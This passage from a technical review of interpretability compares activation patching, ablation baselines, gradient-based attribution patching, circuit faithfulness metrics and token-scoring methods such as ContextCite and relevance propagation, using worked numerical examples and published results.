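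In Pearl's terms, the part of the prompt's effect that goes through the head is an indirect effect of the prompt and a total effect of the head.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish two ways that heads A and B may be connected. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B takes A's output as input and amplifies it. Path patching can separate these cases because it changes A's output only in the input to one chosen receiver.

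### What to put in the head's place

Activation patching is one of several ways to replace a head's output, and the choice of method can change how the heads rank in importance. Suppose a model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and we measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Head A adds 2.0 to this difference on every prompt. Head B adds 1.0 when the subject is plural and subtracts 1.0 when it is singular.

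| Replacement for the head's output | Drop for head A | Drop for head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Its output on "The key on the cabinet" | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Zero ablation ranks A first, although A does nothing to make the verb agree with its subject. The other two replacements leave A's constant contribution in place and rank B first. Both rankings are valid because they measure different effects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for finding an IOI circuit that includes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation for finding one that includes only the mechanism for choosing the right name.

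As Shah and colleagues warned about zeros, a replacement value can do damage of its own. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of what the head knew about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the new value misleads later layers or puts them in a state they never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the head's output with the constant that does the least harm:

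$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x;\, \text{head} = a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so replacing a head's output with one removes all the information the output carried about the prompt. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

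Li and Janson compared ways of replacing the outputs of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces an output with its value on the same sentence with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Random other prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
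| Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation therefore came from the zero itself rather than from missing information. This argues strongly against reading zero-ablation scores as amounts of information. However, optimal ablation requires training the constants for each task.

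The choice of heads also depends on how the corrupted run is made. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared adding random noise to the word vectors with swapping in a different token, using prompts such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. It found that the two methods picked out mostly different heads in GPT-2 small. Token replacement found four heads that earlier work on the task had also identified, and noise found only two of those four.

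*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disagreement between patching and ablation in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. Each of the model's 18 layers has three heads that carry information between columns. The study tested these heads on artificial data in which the target was $a \cdot b + c$. The table gives the largest effect for each head number, in standard deviations.

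| | Restored by patching | Changed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| Head 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| Head 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

Patching gives heads 0 and 2 equal scores, whereas ablation scores head 2 about five times higher than the others. "Head 2" is a different head in every layer, so the two tests single out different parts of the model. On a second dataset, restoring clean outputs at layers 13 and 17 moved some predictions further from the clean answer, which suggests that a clean value can be out of place in a corrupted run. The study covers only two artificial datasets, and its two tests differ in direction and replacement value, so we can't tell which difference moved the peak.

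### Attribution patching

Patching every component takes one model run per component for each pair of prompts. This is practical for a few hundred heads, but not for neurons. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

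Let $a$ be a head's output on the prompt we are running, $a'$ its output on the other prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of the head's output, with everything before the head held fixed. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of the patch:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$. Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If we set $a'$ to zero and use the loss as the output, the size of this term is the mask gradient that Michel and colleagues used for pruning.

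Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter. They rank components by its absolute value, averaged over prompt pairs, and then run actual activation patching on the top ones. Patching removes components with falsely high estimates, so the serious errors are underestimates that leave an important component near the bottom of the list. They found two common causes of these underestimates.

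**Saturation.** Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score exceeds the second's by $s$. The first position then gets weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and barely changes with $s$. If patching a key changes $s$ to −1, the weight falls by 0.729, but a linear estimate from the slope at $s = 6$ gives a fall of only 0.017.

Gradient estimates can be far off when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the answer by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

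AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, addresses each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and uses gradients only from the attention weights onwards, which gives the right change in weight in the saturation example. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that contributes −0.90 leaves the contribution of 1.00.

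On one prompt pair in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the softmax repair. Kramár and colleagues also patch random sets of the remaining components together to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Another remedy for a flat slope is to average slopes taken along the way from one prompt to the other. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, do this for edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output, $z'_u - z_u$, by the gradient at the receiver's input. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the word vectors of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients:

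$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the word vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the loss. Five steps are usually enough. The technique, integrated gradients, comes from work on scoring input tokens, where simple gradients fail for the same reason.

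The third option is to keep the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$ with one extra backward pass, without building the matrix $H$. For large patches, they divide $\delta$ into smaller steps and correct each one. The saturation example shows why this can be necessary.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
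|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.017 |
| One second-order step | −0.077 |
| Average of five slopes, as in integrated gradients | −0.577 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.755 |
| Actual change | −0.729 |

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network reacts to a patch, rather than from curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Recomputing only the nearest softmax, as AtP\* does, would leave much of that error.

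They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow |

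The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on others. On Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error, and on factual completion, the error was still about half the range after five steps.

Where the correction works, it can change which heads enter a circuit. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated words. Its true effect on the IOI task ranks 7th, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a cut-off at 20 heads would leave it out. One second-order step moves it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. For this head the score is 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3.

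A few exact measurements can also reveal errors that many estimates share. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured some heads on a small set of prompts, calculated attribution patching's error for each head, and applied the same correction to later prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79% in two models. On the IOI task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models because the measured prompts were not representative. The exact measurements also take enough compute that the method is worthwhile only over hundreds or thousands of prompts.

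### Testing a whole circuit

Scores for single heads or edges are often a step towards a circuit. The usual test of a circuit keeps its components as they are, replaces everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt, and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. With $m$ as the logit difference, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

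where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model, and values can go above 1 or below 0.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses this measure to compare methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, take the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the model's edges, for values of $k$ from 0.1% to 100%, and summarize the results in two ways:

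$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task strongly, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that match the full model, so 0 is best. Suppose $f$ is 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the other half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, while CMD is 0.5.

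The difference matters because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 2.43 on the IOI task in GPT-2 for a method that averages the scores of four others, which means its circuits had, on average, more than twice the faithfulness of a perfect match. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of another method's lead in CPR on MIB came from overshooting the model in this way. On the tasks it studied, that method had the highest CPR and the worst CMD. CMD is more relevant to attribution, which aims to explain what the model does.

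The table shows CMD for some of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Unit | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Llama-3.1, ARC (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | Edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | Edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
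| EAP-IG | Edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Learned masks | Edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | Whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average, though Arad and colleagues' later comparison found no single best method across tasks. Surprisingly, exact patching of edges did much worse than its own approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, and the effects of single edges need not add up to their combined effect, just as in pruning. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about integrated gradients, whose scores describe a smooth path between two intact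 runs. The model leaves that path once everything outside the circuit is replaced.

Scores for whole heads and MLPs did consistently worse than scores for edges on this measure. Part of the gap arises because MIB counts all of a head's outgoing edges toward circuit size when the head is included. The comparison therefore shows that edges give smaller circuits, but the heads' own scores aren't necessarily less accurate.

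Earlier studies often judged a method by how many components its circuit shared with one found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that this can mislead, because EAP circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits but were often less faithful than EAP-IG circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in faithfulness for circuits that kept 5% of the edges. All 69 EAP-IG circuits had a faithfulness above 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them, with a median of 0.90. Of 59 EAP circuits, 17 fell below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model.

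### How far faithfulness depends on the ablation

Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of replacement values. Miller and colleagues retested the published IOI circuit for GPT-2, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing activations with values from random prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with mean values. Keeping only the circuit's edges, instead of all the edges of its components, gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average partly reflected very high and very low scores balancing out.

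The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing this edge breaks the program, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation. It does not belong under resampling, because positions are the same in every prompt and replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly with the same ablation for finding the circuit and defining the right answer. They had seemed to fail on this model in earlier work, which used resampling to find the circuit and zero ablation to define the right answer.

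*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that circuits from three related gradient methods all fully recovered GPT-2's behaviour on the IOI task under patching. When everything outside the circuits was set to zero, their scores were 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22.

The worse of two circuits can also get the better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of published circuits for the same number of parts from outside them. They called one circuit better than another if it more often gave the intact model's answer on new prompts (or, for the task of completing years, a valid answer). On the year task, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, it was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

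The test of which circuit is better also used resampling, which gives resampling an advantage. Even so, among circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other automatic methods, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals were changing the inputs to the parts of the model that were kept. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the intact model's signals, and this reversed the ranking in 96.

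## Scoring tokens by removal, gradients and relevance propagation

To score tokens, researchers leave the model unchanged and work out how much each part of one text contributed to the output. Some methods delete parts of the text and measure the change in the output. Others estimate that change from gradients. A third group passes the output's value back through the network, layer by layer, to the tokens.

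### Removing tokens and sentences

For token $i$ of a text $x$, the leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The output $f$ can be a logit or the log-probability of a whole response. Each token requires a separate model run, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 runs plus the original one. As with ablating a single head, the score measures only what a token adds when all the others are present.

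ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues built for responses that draw on a supplied text, removes many parts at once. It usually scores sentences, as follows:

1. Let the model answer a question using the full text, and split the text into sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random, with probability 1/2.
3. Run the model on the remaining sentences, the question and the original answer, and record the probability $p$ that it gives to that answer.
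4. Convert $p$ to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. This can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a number confined between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ results, then fit a linear surrogate to them.

The fit solves

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \big(y_r - b - w \cdot v_r\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $v_r$ lists which sentences round $r$ kept and $y_r$ is the converted probability. The weights $w_i$ are the scores. The last term makes this a LASSO regression, which sets small weights to exactly zero. That works well here because only a handful of sentences usually matter to any one statement. The number of rounds then needs to grow with the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

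Unlike a leave-one-out score, a surrogate weight estimates a sentence's effect in texts missing about half of their other sentences. With unlimited rounds and no penalty, the weight would equal the average result across such texts with the sentence present minus the average with it absent. Weighting the rounds differently makes the regression estimate Shapley values, which are covered in the section on redundancy among tokens.

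A sentence can support an answer and still get a low score if the model already knew the fact from training. The score can also be low because the earlier part of the response stays in place while sources are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we score sources for the second statement, the model can always work out the age from the first, so the source that gave the birth year may get no credit.

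### Gradients and completeness

Each token enters the network as a vector $e_i$, and one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to all of these vectors. Gradient times input multiplies each vector by its slope:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

If the output were linear in $e_i$, this score would equal the drop in output from setting $e_i$ to zero. The method is attribution patching applied to the input, with zero as the replacement, and saturation makes it inaccurate in the same way.

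Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $e'$, which represents missing text, to the actual input $e$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a limited number of steps replaces the integral. The scores have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(e) - f(e')$$

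This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate of $\sum_i (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$, and integrating this rate along the line gives the total change.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ as a test case, with values 2, 3 and 4, so $f = 24$. Gradient times input gives each number a score of 24, for a total of 72. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives each number 8, which adds up to 24 as completeness requires.

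The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline keeps $x_2$ at 3, then $x_2$ gets 0 and the other two get 12 each. These scores are also complete. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list zeros, an average input, a random training example and a paraphrase among the common baselines, and ask researchers to report which one they used. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

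### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. Conservation means that the total stays the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)}$$

In a linear layer, neuron $j$ adds up contributions $x_i w_{ij}$ from its inputs, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

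$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 2.0 and two inputs that contribute 3.0 and 1.0, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. An activation function with a single input passes its relevance on unchanged.

Attention needs further rules, because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors and computes the weights with a softmax. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply both. For the product $O_{ip} = \sum_j a_{ij} V_{jp}$, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values:

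$$R_{a_{ij}} = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip}} R_{O_{ip}} \qquad\qquad R_{V_{jp}} = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip}} R_{O_{ip}}$$

The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the raw attention scores $z_{ij}$:

$$R_{z_{ij}} = z_{ij} \Big( R_{a_{ij}} - a_{ij} \sum_m R_{a_{im}} \Big)$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule from gradient times input. Take one row of the softmax, with $g_j$ as the gradient at weight $a_j$, so that $R_{a_j} = a_j g_j$. Raising the score $z_i$ changes its own weight by $a_i(1 - a_i)$ per unit and every other weight by $-a_i a_j$. The chain rule then gives

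$$z_i \sum_j g_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_i} = z_i \Big( a_i g_i - a_i \sum_j a_j g_j \Big)$$

which is the softmax rule. Finally, the product rule splits the relevance of each raw score between the query and the key. A token can therefore get credit for directing attention as well as for the content that a head copies from it.

The softmax rule does not pass on all the relevance it receives. Suppose two positions have raw scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1.0 and the second receives none, the rule sends 2 × (1.0 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first raw score and nothing to the second. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a constant term. They justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero.

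*XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids propagating relevance through the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the values. Researchers call this version CP-LRP. In the one-layer "Rome is in" model from the first section, CP-LRP's scores are the column totals, so they don't reflect how attention shifts when a token is deleted. In vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29, although the AttnLRP maps located objects better.

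Relevance scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote the network. You and colleagues apply the equal-split rule to their product in two ways, first multiplying $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplying $x_2$ by $x_3$:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
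| Relevance, computed as $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance, computed as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Each of the last three rows adds up to the output, but none shows the effect of removing a number, which is 24 for every number. You et al. found the same dependence on grouping in a small image classifier with attention but no softmax. Two versions of the classifier computed the same function in different orders, and their relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

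LRP is also awkward to set up, because existing software needs a modified copy of each model architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code.

### Four tests of token scores

The standard tests remove tokens according to their scores. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring tokens or sentences and $p(\cdot)$ the probability of the original output given some text.

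- **Comprehensiveness**, $p(x) - p(x \setminus T_k)$, is the loss of probability after removing the top $k$. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency**, $p(x) - p(T_k)$, is the loss after keeping only the top $k$. Lower is better.
- **Top-k drop**, $\log p(x) - \log p(x \setminus T_k)$, is comprehensiveness measured in log-probability.
- **Linear datamodeling score (LDS)** uses random removals. For each one, it adds up the scores of the parts that remain and treats the sum as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

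In this invented example, a method gives three sentences A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4. With the full text, the model gives the original answer a probability of 0.95. We then try four removals.

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, C | 2.4 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| B, C | 1.4 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
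| C | 0.4 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2, and with $n = 4$ removals

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8$$

With $k = 2$, the method does very well on the other tests. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the top-2 drop is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The method wrongly ranks A above B, since removing B alone does more damage than removing A alone, but this doesn't affect any of these three results. The mistake does lower the LDS. However, the LDS uses only ranks, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.8.

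### What the comparisons found

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. These covered questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summarization. With 32 rounds, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradient norms, semantic similarity and average attention weights on the top-k drop and the LDS. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, it also outperformed the baselines they tried. Leave-one-out measures the top-1 drop directly, so no method can beat it there, but it needs far more runs on long texts, and the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences and had up to 872.

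Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 rounds take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The rounds can run in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the response.

ContextCite was less accurate with words than with sentences, and its LDS was lower on a reading task used to test both the word-level method and the usual baselines. The ContextCite paper suggests that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words interact more strongly than sentences, which makes a linear model a poorer fit.

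ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text. It gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of automatically optimized ones, though each of these sets had only about 20 texts.

The results for relevance propagation are less consistent. Achtibat et al. report that AttnLRP was more faithful than gradient, attention and perturbation methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, using about as much compute as one backward pass. You et al. compared token scores with leave-one-out scores in BERT, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on whole reviews (IMDB). They also removed tokens one at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. A good ranking produces a large gap between the two curves.

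| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients did badly on both measures, even though it satisfies completeness. Leaving out the softmax rule more than doubled the correlation on single sentences, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On whole reviews, both relevance methods had about twice the gap of leave-one-out. So measuring the exact effect of removing each token on its own is not the best way to choose a large set of tokens to remove, as Michel and colleagues found for heads. BERT is a small model that reads in both directions, so these numbers may not carry over to models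 that generate text.

A recent method for generative models, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, combines several kinds of evidence. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of token $i$ on the token at position $T$ as

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i \,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted value vectors that reach position $T$ through the layers. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the output with respect to the token's vector, so it can detect an influence even where the gradient is zero. $I_i$ measures how much the model's predicted distribution changes after masking the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

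Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods using Soft-NC and Soft-NS, versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that perturb tokens to varying degrees instead of deleting them. Higher scores are better on both. The table shows Soft-NC, then Soft-NS, on a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". ReAgent scores tokens without using the model's internals.

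| Method | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3-Medium 14B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 / 2.31 | 10.8 / 2.35 | 9.9 / 2.60 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 / 0.37 | 1.66 / 0.38 | 1.55 / 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 / 0.45 | 1.95 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 / 0.03 | 1.50 / 0.04 | 1.17 / 0.58 |

HETA also came first on the two other datasets, which ask for explanations of characters' actions and continuations of biographies. The size of its lead is uncertain, however. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that Soft-NC and Soft-NS compare methods fairly only if every method keeps the same expected amount of the input, because otherwise a method's result depends partly on how large or spread out its scores are. Pramanik and colleagues used the versions without this control. ContextCite was also at a disadvantage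 because it was designed mainly for sentences.

A second HETA result has a more serious problem. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. They defined a score as the attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the attribution on those in the story, with all attribution adding up to 1. This score cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so the numbers must come from some other calculation. The labels for the relevant words came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, although a caption describes them as human annotations.

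*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests gradient times input, a gradient estimate of Shapley values, and token removal on six models. It uses only seven prompts, which is too few to settle how the methods rank.

### Deleted text is unnatural text

The main objection to removing tokens is that the resulting text is unlike the model's usual input, so a change in the output may come from the strangeness of the text as well as from the missing information. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing for heads also applies to tokens.

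Consider a model that reads "The dogs on the hill" and prefers "are" to "is" by a logit difference of 3.0. Deleting "dogs" leaves "The on the hill", and the difference falls to −0.5, perhaps because the model now treats "hill" as the subject. If we write "The sheep on the hill" instead, the text stays grammatical but no longer shows whether the subject is singular or plural, and the difference is 0.5. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the sentence about sheep, we can split the invented effect of 3.5 into two parts:

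$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(\tilde{x})}_{\text{lost information: } 2.5} + \underbrace{f(\tilde{x}) - f(x_{\setminus i})}_{\text{strange text: } 1.0}$$

The objection applies to the tests of these scores as much as to the scores themselves. Gradient and relevance methods delete nothing, but researchers usually judge them by deleting the tokens they rank highest. Integrated gradients also has a similar problem, because the points between the baseline and the real input are blends of vectors that need not correspond to any word.

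One reply is to use natural replacements, as in the sentence about sheep. This makes token scoring similar to activation patching, which also compares two ordinary prompts. But the result depends on the replacement. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists a paraphrase, an uninformative filler and an incorrect alternative as possible substitutes for a step in a model's reasoning. A paraphrase keeps the information, so it tests only the effect of the wording, while an incorrect alternative adds misleading information.

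We could also average over many natural replacements. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways of defining the output when only a set $S$ of tokens is present:

$$v_{\text{reference}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}) \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first puts fixed reference values in the empty places. The second averages over real texts that agree with the tokens in $S$. This avoids strange text but requires estimating which texts are likely. It can also give a score near zero to a token the model relies on. If we keep "Eiffel" and ask for natural replacements for the next word, nearly all will be "Tower", so replacing "Tower" will barely change the input.

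Scoring whole sentences is simpler because a paragraph usually stays grammatical when one is removed, but the removal can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Sentence scores also can't show which word mattered.

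The objection is much stronger against a claim that the score measures how much information a word carries than against a claim about the effect of deleting text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to shorten texts to their highest-scoring sentences, and Llama-3-8B then answered questions more accurately on two datasets. Because they were deleting sentences, a score that included every effect of deletion was the right one to use.

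### Masking attention instead of deleting

Another option is to leave the token in the text but mask it so that the model can't attend to it. You et al. removed tokens from BERT's input this way. The other tokens keep their positions, but the model still has to process a sentence with a word missing, and You et al. acknowledge that such inputs may differ from those it was trained on.

The effect of removing a token also depends on which positions can no longer read it. *CASE* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before an answer, and blocks attention from the answer to the instruction in every head and layer. This cuts the direct path, but information from the instruction can still reach the answer through the reasoning, because the model read the instruction while writing it.

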